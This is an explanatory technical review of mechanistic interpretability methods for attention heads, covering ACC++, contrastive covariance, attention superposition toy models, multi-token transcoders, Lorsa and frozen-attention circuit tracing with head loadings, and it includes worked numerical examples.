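The full trace, which started from three name movers, extends the account by Wang, Variengien and colleagues. It shows that the name movers' keys at "Mary" are prepared very early in the model, by heads they had not identified. It also includes head 2.8, which attends to the verb of giving and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6. Finally, it shows how the redundant routes that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had suspected connect to one another in layers 7 to 9.

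The most frequent connections involved 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 known heads that the trace could have reached. The other ten could be real parts of the circuit or mistakes. As a test, Franco and Crovella removed only the part of individual connections that lay along the signal directions. This typically changed the length of the residual stream by less than 1%. In almost every case they tried, removing this part lowered the model's preference for the right name, and strengthening it raised that preference.

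However, removing some of the signals that reach name mover 9.6 improved the model's answers, even though it lowered the head's attention scores. A signal can therefore cause a head to attend to a token without helping the model with the task.

### From ACC to ACC++

The next version of the method, in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025), aimed more precisely to find a few earlier components and a small set of directions without which the head would not have attended to the token. This is attention-causal communication (ACC). The method replaced the softmax with relative attention, which is the token's score minus the average score of its rivals. Averaging can hide a strong rival. Suppose a token has a score of 6, one rival has 7 and eight others have −20. The average rival score is −17, so relative attention is 23, yet the token receives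 only 27% of the attention.

Franco and colleagues' 2026 version, ACC++, works with the full softmax and redefines a candidate as one component's output along one direction. ACC chose components and directions separately, so each chosen component came with a set of directions. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the new definition gives roughly 7,500 candidates on the query side, and most of the signals that ACC++ selects lie along a single direction.

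The group tested ACC++ on the indirect object task, on comparing years ("greater than") and on choosing a gendered pronoun. The table shows the average number of edges per circuit.

| Task | Model | ACC | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| Pronoun | GPT-2 Small | 263 | 28 |
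| Pronoun | Pythia-160M | 132 | 52 |
| Pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 |
| Greater than | GPT-2 Small | 594 | 81 |
| Greater than | Pythia-160M | 177 | 88 |

Smaller circuits are easier to inspect, but they can leave out real causes. ACC++ stops removing candidates as soon as the attention weight falls below its threshold. If three components support the attention and removing the strongest is enough to bring the weight below the threshold, the circuit omits the other two. The circuit therefore contains signals the head needed, but may not include every signal that produced the attention.

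To test whether the signals are readable, Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each one from the texts where it was strongest. A judge model then used the description to tell such texts from random ones. Its median accuracy was 0.70 for GPT-2 Small, 0.65 for Pythia and 0.60 for Gemma, compared with 0.76 for SAE features in an earlier study. In a statistical test of whether each description worked better on the signal's own texts than on random ones, 63% of the signals passed in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma, the largest of the three models. The group says this test separates signal from noise but does not fully measure how good a description is.

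Some of the readable signals agree with earlier work. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first. When the right answer is the second name, four heads mark it as the "second item in a parallel pair", and name mover 9.9 uses that mark to attend to the name. When the right answer is the first name, the same head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Ge and colleagues had used dictionaries and feature pairs to find a similar contrast between a "name that follows 'and'" and a central name. Since ACC++ uses no dictionary, the agreement makes both accounts more credible, at least for prompts where the answer is the second name.

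Franco and colleagues studied the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits for the four languages shared components but often used different signals. Circuits for related languages were more alike, though this comparison rests on only six language pairs.

### Starting from a named property

Lee and colleagues begin with a property that might guide attention, such as belonging to the category "fruit". For many queries $q$, they take one key $k_+$ that matches the query on this property and one key $k_-$ that does not, with everything else held constant. They then subtract one average product from the other:

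$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k_+^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k_-^\top].$$

They call $\Delta C$ a contrastive covariance. Suppose a query has two independent properties, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The matching key is $(a, c)$ and the other is $(-a, c)$, where $c$ is random but the same in both. The difference is then

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

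Only the first property remains in $\Delta C$, and an SVD of this matrix shows how many dimensions the property occupies and which query and key directions represent it. When Lee and colleagues trained heads on artificial data, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for both properties.

They applied it to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads in these models act as filters, which means that they attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. In Llama, each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) occupied a single dimension. To test the resulting five-dimensional subspace, Lee and colleagues exchanged the parts of two keys that lie in it:

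$$\tilde k_1 = k_1 + P(k_2 - k_1), \qquad \tilde k_2 = k_2 + P(k_1 - k_2).$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. For example, the exchange moved attention from a fruit to an animal, and it worked much better than an exchange in five random dimensions. Some attention did not move, so these heads also use something the method did not capture.

The other application concerned binding, or how a model keeps track of what belongs with what. Each prompt lists nine objects and their boxes, in sentences such as "The jam is in Box Z", and ends with a question such as which box holds the jam. A head could find the box using the object's position in the list or the object's identity. Lee and colleagues isolated position by always asking about the same object and shuffling the order of the list. For identity, they compared each prompt with a copy whose question was about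 a different object in the same position.

Place usually occupied two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part of the keys moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The place directions also worked for objects the researchers had not used to find them, which suggests they are not tied to one object.

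Lee and colleagues then divided each attention score into a part for place, a part for identity and a remainder. In one example, the place part wrongly favoured one box while the identity part favoured another. The final attention weights could have hidden this difference. The division depends on which part they remove from the query first, because any overlap between the two is counted in that part.

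Each label is only as reliable as the comparison behind it. The binding comparison controls closely for other differences, but in the category comparison the non-matching keys are the other items in the list, so the category subspace could also contain properties that tend to accompany the category.

### Compared with trained dictionaries

Unlike a dictionary, an SVD has no error term and can't use capacity on directions that the head doesn't read. Its main drawback is that a head has far fewer directions than things it may need to distinguish. If a duplicate-token head in GPT-2 Small has to recognise any of about 50,000 tokens, these tokens share 64 directions, and no direction can represent just one of them. A dictionary, by contrast, can contain a feature for "Web" and show that this feature made the match.

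Dictionary features are also easier to connect into a circuit. Several heads can read the same feature, which can be a single node, whereas each head has its own singular directions. A graph with transcoders can also trace what led an MLP layer to produce a signal, but ACC++ does not.

Contrastive subspaces are found by testing properties that researchers name in advance, so they can't reveal a property nobody thought to test. Wynroe and Sharkey found their first-token feature in a trained dictionary without looking for it, but a researcher using contrastive covariances would have had to suspect its role first. Lee and colleagues suggest searching for subspaces without naming properties in advance. They expect this to be difficult because different properties occupy different numbers of dimensions, and two components that both direct attention to the same token may be hard to tell apart.

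## Is the single attention head the right unit for a feature circuit?

A single attention head is often the wrong unit for a feature circuit. Many attention behaviours seem to span several heads, and many heads seem to serve several behaviours, as the attention superposition hypothesis proposes. Explaining one head's attention score may therefore explain only part of a behaviour, and the terms in that explanation may partly belong to other behaviours. Researchers have responded by training replacements for attention layers, with units that are easier to interpret than heads, but analysts still have to explain why each unit attends where it does.

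### Toy models with few heads

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan proposed the hypothesis in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, by analogy with features that share neurons. They trained one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually common. In one, 4 follows 1 if 0 appeared earlier, and in another, 5 follows 2 under the same condition.

These patterns cause the same problem as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A head that attends back to 0 copies the same information whether it attends from 1 or 2, so it can't promote 4 after 1 without also promoting it after 2. When the data contained more such patterns than the model had heads, the model used at least two heads for each pattern. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan therefore advised caution in studying one head in isolation.

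Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked out how a two-head version solves the task. One head always attends to the current token and promotes whatever would complete a pattern. If the text contains a 0, the other head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output. The table illustrates this with invented strengths of 3.

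| Earlier token | Current token | Head that always attends to the current token | Head that looks for 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Raises 4 by 3 | Writes nothing | Raises 4 by 3 |
| 0 | 2 | Raises 5 by 3 | Writes nothing | Raises 5 by 3 |
| Not 0 | 1 | Raises 4 by 3 | Lowers 4 by 3 | No change |
| Not 0 | 2 | Raises 5 by 3 | Lowers 5 by 3 | No change |

Two heads can handle many of these patterns without error, so the model had enough heads after all. The July update says it is no longer clear that "superposition" is the best description. Trained models also divide the patterns between heads less neatly than the table does, with each head handling some of them.

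This mechanism is hard for a feature circuit to capture. When 0 is present, the head that detects it writes nothing, so a value-path graph has no edge through that head. The graph shows only that 1 promotes 4 through a second head, which attends to 1. Splitting the second head's score would explain why a token attends to itself. The influence of 0 lies entirely in the first head's attention pattern. An analyst who splits scores only for heads that carried information would miss it.

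In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Greenspan and Wynroe (2023) studied a task where the answer depends on two earlier tokens. Each token is a number from 1 to 4, and each of the ten unordered pairs has its own answer. A model with two heads got every answer right.

Each head has a fixed ranking of the tokens and attends to the highest-ranked one in the text. One head's ranking is 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other's is 1, 4, 3, 2. If the text contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3. This rules out a 2, which ranks higher, so the head promotes the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to 4, which rules out a 1, so it promotes the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads promote.

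Neither head's output identifies the answer by itself. However, a single head with at least four dimensions can also solve the task, so the model doesn't need to divide the work. After a commenter raised this, one author agreed that a distributed solution is not enough to count as true superposition, but thought the case was stronger for one-dimensional heads, where two heads still solved the task perfectly.

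A later toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) compresses behaviours by design. It starts with five invented attention behaviours, each with its own sparse pattern and sparse OV weights, and learns to reproduce their combined effect with two heads. Each behaviour $k$ has two mixing weights, $m_k$, which determine how much of its pattern and its OV weights go into each head. If $A^k$ is the behaviour's pattern and $X W^k$ is the content it copies, multiplying out the two heads gives

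$$\text{output} = \sum_{k,l} (m_k \cdot m_l)\, A^k X W^l.$$

The terms with $k = l$ are the intended behaviours. The others are interference, in which the content of one behaviour moves along the pattern of another. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so five behaviours must interfere. If their directions are evenly spaced around a circle, $m_k \cdot m_l$ is about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest.

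This is tolerable if most unwanted content is zero, which is more likely when the OV weights are sparse. A ReLU after the heads can also remove some negative interference. The Anthropic team found an arrangement much like that of features in superposition, but usually not when the OV weights were dense. However, the team gave the model its attention patterns, so the result doesn't show whether the query-key circuits of two real heads could produce such mixtures.

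### Why explaining one head isn't enough

When a behaviour spans several heads, its effective pattern is a weighted sum of theirs:

$$P_{ij} = \sum_h w_h A^h_{ij}.$$

Suppose a behaviour depends on one head's contribution minus another's, so the heads have weights 1 and −1. The first head gives 0.5 of its attention to the relevant token and 0.4 to a distractor. The second gives 0.1 to the relevant token and 0.4 to the distractor. Their weighted sum is 0.4 on the relevant token and 0 on the distractor.

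An analyst who explains why the first head attends to the distractor is explaining something this behaviour cancels. Explaining the first head's 0.5 leaves out why the second head gave the relevant token only 0.1. The analyst can't simplify the task by adding the two heads' scores before splitting them, because each head has its own softmax.

A graph can involve many heads. In one example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), more than forty of GPT-2's heads were needed to account for 80% of the attribution. After further training made attention sparse, five were enough. Across ten graphs, reaching 90% took on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions in the sparse model. A graph contains many behaviours, so these counts don't measure how far any one behaviour spreads. They show how many scores an analyst might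 have to split, and that a model can work with fewer, although the sparse model's circuits may differ from those in the original.

Some researchers keep the head as the unit on purpose. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and trains a separate encoder for each head. This design ties each feature to a known head, but a behaviour that spans three heads would appear as three features, and the analyst would have to discover that they belong together.

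### Training a wider attention layer

Jermyn and colleagues first tried to undo attention superposition with an attention replacement layer, which has many more heads than the original layer and is trained to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Training also rewards simple heads, so that each might carry out one behaviour.

The difficulty is to separate unrelated behaviours without also breaking up a behaviour that needs several dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues found that a penalty of this form has the right properties in theory:

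$$\sum_h \left( \|W^h_{QK}\|_* \, \|W^h_{OV}\|_* \right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1.$$

Here $\|W\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. A small example shows why $\beta$ has to lie in this range. Suppose $\beta = 0.75$ and four unrelated skip-trigrams each require one singular value of 1 in both matrices. Four separate heads would each have a penalty of 1, for a total of 4. One head for all four would have two nuclear norms of 4 and a penalty of $16^{0.75} = 8$, so the penalty is lower with separate heads.

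Suppose instead that an induction behaviour matches along four directions and copies along four others. A single head again has a penalty of 8. If we ignore the softmax, replacing that head with one-dimensional heads would take one for each of the 16 combinations of a matching and a copying direction, for a total penalty of 16. The penalty therefore keeps this behaviour in a single head.

The team found some heads for particular skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy. Training was hard to improve because the design had many adjustable parts and no clear measure of success. Large numbers of heads were also hard to run efficiently. The team thought the approach could probably work, though not easily, and moved on to simpler experiments.

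### Features that travel along several heads

The simpler design was the multi-token transcoder. It leaves the layer's attention patterns as they are and learns which features to move along them:

1. An encoder reads the residual stream at each source position $j$ and computes feature activations $f_{k,j}$, much as an SAE does.
2. Each feature $k$ has a trained weight $w_{k,h}$ for every head in the layer. These weights combine the heads' patterns into one pattern for the feature, which carries its activation to the destination $i$:

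$$g_{k,i} = \sum_j \Big( \sum_h w_{k,h} A^h_{ij} \Big) f_{k,j}.$$

3. A decoder turns the activations that arrive into the predicted output, $\hat y_i = \sum_k g_{k,i}\, d_k$.

The design can also include an artificial head that attends only to the current token, which lets a feature stay at the same position. A multi-token transcoder with this head can learn to replace an attention layer and the following MLP together.

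Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s or the point where repetitive code breaks its pattern. Induction features rely mainly on known induction heads, and several of them often have almost identical head weights. Another common type adds attention to the current token and subtracts attention to the previous one, which no single head can do because attention weights are never negative. The team wasn't sure what this type of feature is for.

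To test whether features need more than one head, the team trained a version in which each feature could use only one. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. The team took these results as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

The result is good evidence that behaviours span heads, but weaker evidence that a layer has more behaviours than heads. Two heads doing the same job would also put the restricted version at a disadvantage, because it would need a separate copy of each feature for each head. Choosing one head per feature might also make training harder.

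### Are where and what separate?

An analyst could simplify the problem by studying separately what a layer moves and where the layer moves it. Jermyn and colleagues made two comparisons to test whether the model itself separates the two.

One comparison used SAE features, moving each through whichever head carried it most in the given text. Features from the multi-token transcoder looked slightly cleaner. Each method had an advantage, though. A multi-token transcoder can use several heads, but its head weights are fixed, while each SAE feature could use only one head, which could change with the text.

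In the other comparison, mentioned earlier, features learned together with the way they move did better than features taken from an SAE. Both sides had to use one head per feature. Many of the SAE-based features attended broadly or had several unrelated meanings. This is better evidence that where a head attends and what it moves belong together, though much of it rests on the team's own inspection of features.

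Behaviours may also span layers. To study this, the team trained SAEs on the value vectors of all heads in layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. One SAE covering both layers needed about half the L0 of two separate SAEs to reach the same error. The team considered this significant evidence that attention representations cross layers.

At least part of this saving can be explained by the residual stream, which carries many features from one layer to the next. Both layers compute their values from it, so a single dictionary can represent a shared feature once, even if the two layers use it for unrelated purposes. Value vectors contain no attention weights, so the test shows that the layers have similar content available to move, but not that they move it together. The choice of layers may also have favoured sharing, since both perform induction.

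Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat all these results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. They also stress that a multi-token transcoder cannot explain where a model attends, because it takes the attention patterns from the original layer. If a feature uses three heads, the analyst must still explain three attention patterns.

### Thousands of narrow heads

A team at Fudan University called OpenMOSS succeeded in training a wide replacement layer at a larger scale. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* introduces Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, which supplied the sparse replacement heads mentioned earlier. A Lorsa head reads one direction $w_v$ at the source and writes one direction $w_o$ at the destination. Its activation is

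$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, (w_v \cdot x_j),$$

and its output is $z_i w_o$. At each position, only the heads with the largest activations contribute to the layer's output. Unlike a multi-token transcoder, Lorsa learns its own queries and keys.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
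| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

Lorsa has far fewer QK circuits than heads because groups of heads share each circuit, 64 heads per group in Pythia and 128 in Llama. Giving every Lorsa head in Llama its own queries and keys of the usual size would take about 34 billion parameters per layer, several times as many as the entire Llama model has. Using fewer query and key dimensions would reduce the parameter count, but it hurts performance, especially when there are fewer dimensions than in the original heads.

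One Lorsa head in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". It helps predict "you" when the current token is "thank" and a phrase like "thank you" has appeared before. Its query contains features for the current word, and its key contains features for "you" and for the word before it. Two of the original induction heads, 5.0 and 5.7, contribute almost equally to this behaviour, so the Lorsa head lets an analyst examine one attention pattern instead of two.

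Other Lorsa heads perform induction for surnames, abbreviations or Italian text. The 2026 conference version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* adds examples of heads that perform induction on characters rather than whole tokens.

In Llama-3.1-8B, some Lorsa heads fetch the numbers in simple sums. Given "36+62=", three heads carry information about 36 to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three other heads respond to numbers from 55 to 99, numbers from 38 to 63, and numbers ending in 2, which leaves only 62. This doesn't prove that later layers combine the heads' information in this way.

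The team also estimated how many original heads each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M draws on. For about half, a single original head supplied at least 90% of the output. About a quarter needed two heads to reach that level, an eighth needed three, and an eighth needed more. The main text gives a lower figure, with only about 25% of Lorsa heads spanning several original heads, so the exact share is unclear. If every Lorsa head were split into one copy per original head, the first breakdown would give at least 1.9 times as many units. That is close to the lower end of the range Jermyn and colleagues found when they limited features to one head, although the models and measures differ.

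Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features. GPT-4o described samples of 100 heads and 100 features from each layer of Pythia-160M, then used its descriptions to predict where they would be active or which earlier tokens contributed to them. Lorsa scored higher in six of the 24 comparisons and the SAEs in three, while the other 15 showed no significant difference. Lorsa's reconstruction error was generally higher, but its task is harder because it has to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE receives the output it has to reproduce. Most of the trained units were inactive in both methods.

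### Do Lorsa heads explain their own patterns?

Lorsa heads make attention patterns simpler to study but don't explain them. A Lorsa head still computes an attention score from a query and a key with as many dimensions as in an ordinary attention head, and the analyst still has to split that score into features.

The shared QK circuits also limit how specific an explanation can be. All the heads in a group attend to the same places and differ only in what they read and write. An explanation of the shared pattern therefore applies to the whole group, and some groups contain heads with no clear semantic connection. A head can look selective because it reads a narrow direction, even if its attention pattern is broad. The OpenMOSS team considers this sharing a significant limitation.

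Lorsa's attention patterns may also differ from the original model's, because Lorsa learns to match the layer's output, and different patterns can produce the same output. In one test, training Lorsa's query and key weights from scratch left 11.3% of the variance unexplained, while keeping the original heads' weights fixed left 12.4%, so the original weights did nearly as well. Explaining why a Lorsa head attends to a token explains the original model only if the original model attends there for the same reason.

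The team nevertheless built a complete circuit in a two-layer model by replacing the attention layers with Lorsa and the MLPs with transcoders. They recovered the induction circuit by alternating between attribution through these parts and splitting attention scores, but the model was too small to show more interesting behaviour. In early attempts elsewhere, they failed to find Lorsa heads that shape the queries or keys of later ones, a kind of connection that a closed circuit needs.

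OpenMOSS has since combined Lorsa and transcoders in what it calls a complete replacement model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced the Neuronpedia graphs for Qwen3-1.7B mentioned earlier in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The graphs use this replacement model and show Lorsa heads as nodes alongside transcoder features. The lists of contributors to each head's attention include single features as well as pairs.

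Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents these lists as the reason a Lorsa head attends from one position to another. An analyst can use them to continue a trace through the query and key, but they describe the replacement's attention scores. The announcement gives no figures for how much of a score the listed features cover or how closely the replacement's attention matches Qwen3-1.7B's. A direct test of the explanation would be to remove a listed feature from the original model's queries or keys and check whether attention changes as the graph predicts.

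## What did freezing attention patterns make possible, and what did it give up?

Freezing attention patterns gave every edge in a feature circuit an exact value for one prompt, which let researchers at Anthropic trace a commercial model's computation from prompt to output. But their graphs did not show why a head attended to a token or which head carried an edge. A follow-up four months later recovered much of this information for individual prompts, but its treatment of MLP layers was no longer exact.

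### Building the frozen model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a simplified copy of the model for each prompt they studied:

1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but helps to predict the output of the MLP in that layer and in every later one.
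2. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded its attention patterns and normalisation divisors. The copy uses these recorded values as constants.
3. At each layer and position, they added the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to predict. These error terms are also constants.

On this prompt, the copy reproduces the original model's activations and outputs exactly, but only because it includes the error terms. An 18-layer research model with only its MLPs replaced gave the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, even with the largest transcoder.

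The only nonlinear step left in the copy is the threshold that a feature's input must exceed before the feature becomes active. Write $h_t$ for the input to feature $t$ and $a_s$ for the activation of an earlier node $s$. Apart from constant biases,

$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t}, \qquad E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up the contributions of every route from $s$ to $t$ that doesn't pass through another feature. Some routes run straight along the residual stream, and others go through the value paths of one or more heads.

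Suppose a feature has incoming edges of 3, 1 and −0.5. Its input is their sum, 3.5, and removing the source of the 3 lowers that input to 0.5 in the frozen copy of the model. Each source's contribution is well defined because queries and keys no longer vary, so the analyst doesn't have to divide credit for their product between them.

### What exact edges allowed

In the frozen copy, the gradient gives the exact direct effect along an edge, which the gradient methods described earlier only estimated. One backward pass from a feature therefore gives its edges from all earlier nodes, and the compute needed to build a graph grows only in proportion to the number of active features.

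Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues need a way to find the important ones. They take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and divide it by the total size of all edges into the same target. If $S$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

$$S + S^2 + S^3 + \dots = (I - S)^{-1} - I.$$

If feature A supplies half of feature B's input, and B supplies 40% of the output's input, the path from A through B to the output has a strength of 0.2. Keeping only the most influential nodes and edges typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

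The results were most informative where the MLPs did most of the computation. Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "95". The graph shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to "98". The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became the one that 9 + 9 would give. Attention has to bring both numbers to the equals sign, but the interesting part is what later features do with them, so freezing the attention patterns loses little here.

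Other researchers could reproduce this kind of analysis on open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) introduced *circuit-tracer*, a public library that builds such graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. In Google's Gemma-2 2B, they found features for "Texas" on a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed these features and strengthened features for "California", the model's most likely answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

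### What the frozen graph leaves out

Freezing attention patterns gives up information about why a head attended where it did, because the graph has no edges for features' effects on attention. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph has clear paths to the output from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but shows almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing attention patterns, for instance because the acronym already contains its "N".

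The edges don't identify heads either, because an edge between distant layers adds up every route through the heads in between. If one head contributes 3 and another −2, the graph shows only an edge of 1, even if their attention patterns have quite different causes.

Freezing attention patterns also affects interventions. In the earlier example, a name feature contributed 2.11 through a head. Removing the query feature that guided the head would reduce this to 0.04 if the pattern could change, but with the pattern frozen, the contribution stays at 2.11. Ameisen and colleagues kept patterns fixed in their own interventions, so those tests could not detect that an edge depended on a query feature.

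Fixed patterns also make some tests too easy to pass. If the graph has a direct edge from one feature to another, suppressing the first will almost automatically weaken the second, because the weights and the attention between them are both fixed. A more informative test is whether the change then spreads to later features and the output as the graph predicts. On 20 prompts, the group found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it. That is good evidence for the value path, but little evidence about influence through attention patterns.

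In another test, the group disturbed the original model and the frozen copy in the same way, with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The changes then differed more with each layer, especially in size. The group suspects that the frozen normalisation divisors are partly responsible, since only the original model's divisors can adjust to a disturbance.

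Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases the missing attention circuits make their graphs "essentially useless". Their simplest example is the "Aunt Sally" prompt, and they concede that its graph could count as a step backwards because earlier methods had already explained induction in small models.

Their other example is the question "In what year did World War II end?", with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on tokens that follow "(B", but doesn't show how the model chose that option. They investigated manually and found three features that seem to mark the correct answer, and interventions showed that these features matter. They could only guess how the features guided attention.

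A graph can omit why the model attends to a token and still score well on the group's measure of completeness, which is how much of the influence in the graph comes from features rather than error nodes. With a perfect transcoder, the graph for "Aunt Sally" would have no error nodes, but it still wouldn't show that the first "Aunt" is the reason for attending to "Sally".

### Why an edge can't simply be divided among heads

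To explain the attention behind an edge, an analyst first has to know which heads carried that edge. Kamath and colleagues found that identifying the heads is hard in a transcoder graph because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features.

With frozen patterns, an attention layer leaves the residual stream in place and adds the output of each of its $H$ heads. Let $M_{\ell,h}$ stand for everything head $h$ does in layer $\ell$, including its pattern and its value path. The effect of $L$ layers is then a product:

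$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \Big( I + \sum_{h=1}^{H} M_{\ell,h} \Big).$$

Multiplying this out gives $(H+1)^L$ terms, because at each layer a route either stays on the residual stream or goes through one of the heads. With twelve heads per layer, two layers give 169 terms and six layers give about 4.8 million. Many of these terms also contain several routes through different intermediate positions.

The backward pass avoids this problem by working through one layer at a time, so it finds the total without listing the routes. An analyst could also measure everything that passes through one chosen head, but a route through two heads would count towards both.

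Kamath and colleagues avoid long routes by placing features at every layer, which they call checkpointing. They tried three ways of doing this:

- Multi-token transcoders replace the attention layers with features that travel along combinations of heads in a single layer.
- SAEs on attention outputs add their features to the graph as nodes next to the transcoder features.
- SAEs on the residual stream provide nodes at every layer, with edges only between neighbouring layers.

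In each case, an edge can pass through several heads in parallel but never in sequence. With twelve heads in a layer, an edge between two positions has twelve contributions to inspect instead of millions.

The group chose SAEs on the residual stream because reconstruction errors built up across layers with the other two options. But these SAEs only describe the stream before and after an MLP and don't replace the MLP itself, so the edges through it have to rely on gradients through its neurons.

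For instance, if one feature keeps a neuron off, the neuron's gradient is zero and none of its inputs receives any attribution. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that edges through MLPs may therefore be hard to interpret or specific to the prompt. Transcoders had removed this drawback.

Checkpointing can also make graphs longer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer. If each layer has its own SAE, a feature that persists through the model will probably appear as a similar chain.

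### Head loadings

With features in place at each layer, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to an edge. They call this contribution a head loading. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t\, A^h_{ij} \left( d_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, d_s \right).$$

The formula is like the earlier one for an edge, except that it uses the target's decoder direction $d_t$ instead of its encoder direction and multiplies by the target's activation $a_t$. The group leaves out the encoders because an SAE on the residual stream uses them only to infer which features are active.

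The loading is the dot product of what the head writes at the target position because of the source feature, $A^h_{ij} W^h_{OV}\, a_s d_s$, and the target feature's part of the residual stream, $a_t d_t$. A large positive loading means that the head, in moving the source feature's content, wrote in the target feature's direction.

Suppose the source has an activation of 4 and the target an activation of 2. One head gives the source position a weight of 0.88 and has a product of 0.6 in the brackets. Another gives it a weight of 0.018 and has a product of −0.5. Their loadings are

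$$4 \times 2 \times 0.88 \times 0.6 \approx 4.22, \qquad 4 \times 2 \times 0.018 \times (-0.5) \approx -0.07.$$

Now that the analyst knows the first head's attention needs explaining, they can apply QK attribution to that head's score for the two positions. Ge and colleagues had already split scores into feature pairs, but they relied on earlier manual work to identify the important heads, as Kamath and colleagues note. With head loadings, the analyst can start from any edge that crosses positions.

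The head loadings also suggest where to intervene. Kamath and colleagues change a feature only in the queries or keys of the heads with high loadings, without changing the content those heads can copy. This tests the feature's effect on attention separately from its effect through the value path.

### Induction

In the "Aunt Sally" example, head loadings showed that a small set of heads carried the edges from the "Sally" features to the output. According to the QK attributions, these heads combine a general search for names with a more specific search for the name of an aunt or uncle.

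The specific search depends on an earlier step where the first "Aunt" marks the token after it. Many edges connect "Aunt" features at the first "Aunt" to "the last token was Aunt" features at "Sally", and nearly all the strong ones go through the same heads. These heads' scores come mainly from pairing first-name features in the query with key features for a title that precedes a name. The repair therefore recovers the influence of the first "Aunt", which the frozen graph left out.

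To test the later match, the group chose 3% to 10% of the model's heads, all with high loadings. They changed the strength of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in the keys of these heads. Removing the features stopped the induction completely, and the model predicted common names for aunts instead. This is strong evidence that the features direct attention to "Sally", because the "Sally" content was still available to copy. The test did not examine the earlier step between the first "Aunt" and "Sally".

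### Antonyms

When prompted in French with "The opposite of 'small' is", Haiku answers "grand" ("big"). The graph made with frozen attention patterns had edges from features for "small" to features for "large". Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues had suspected that certain heads reverse a word's meaning as they copy it, but they could not use the graph to confirm this or to find out what made such heads attend to "petit" ("small").

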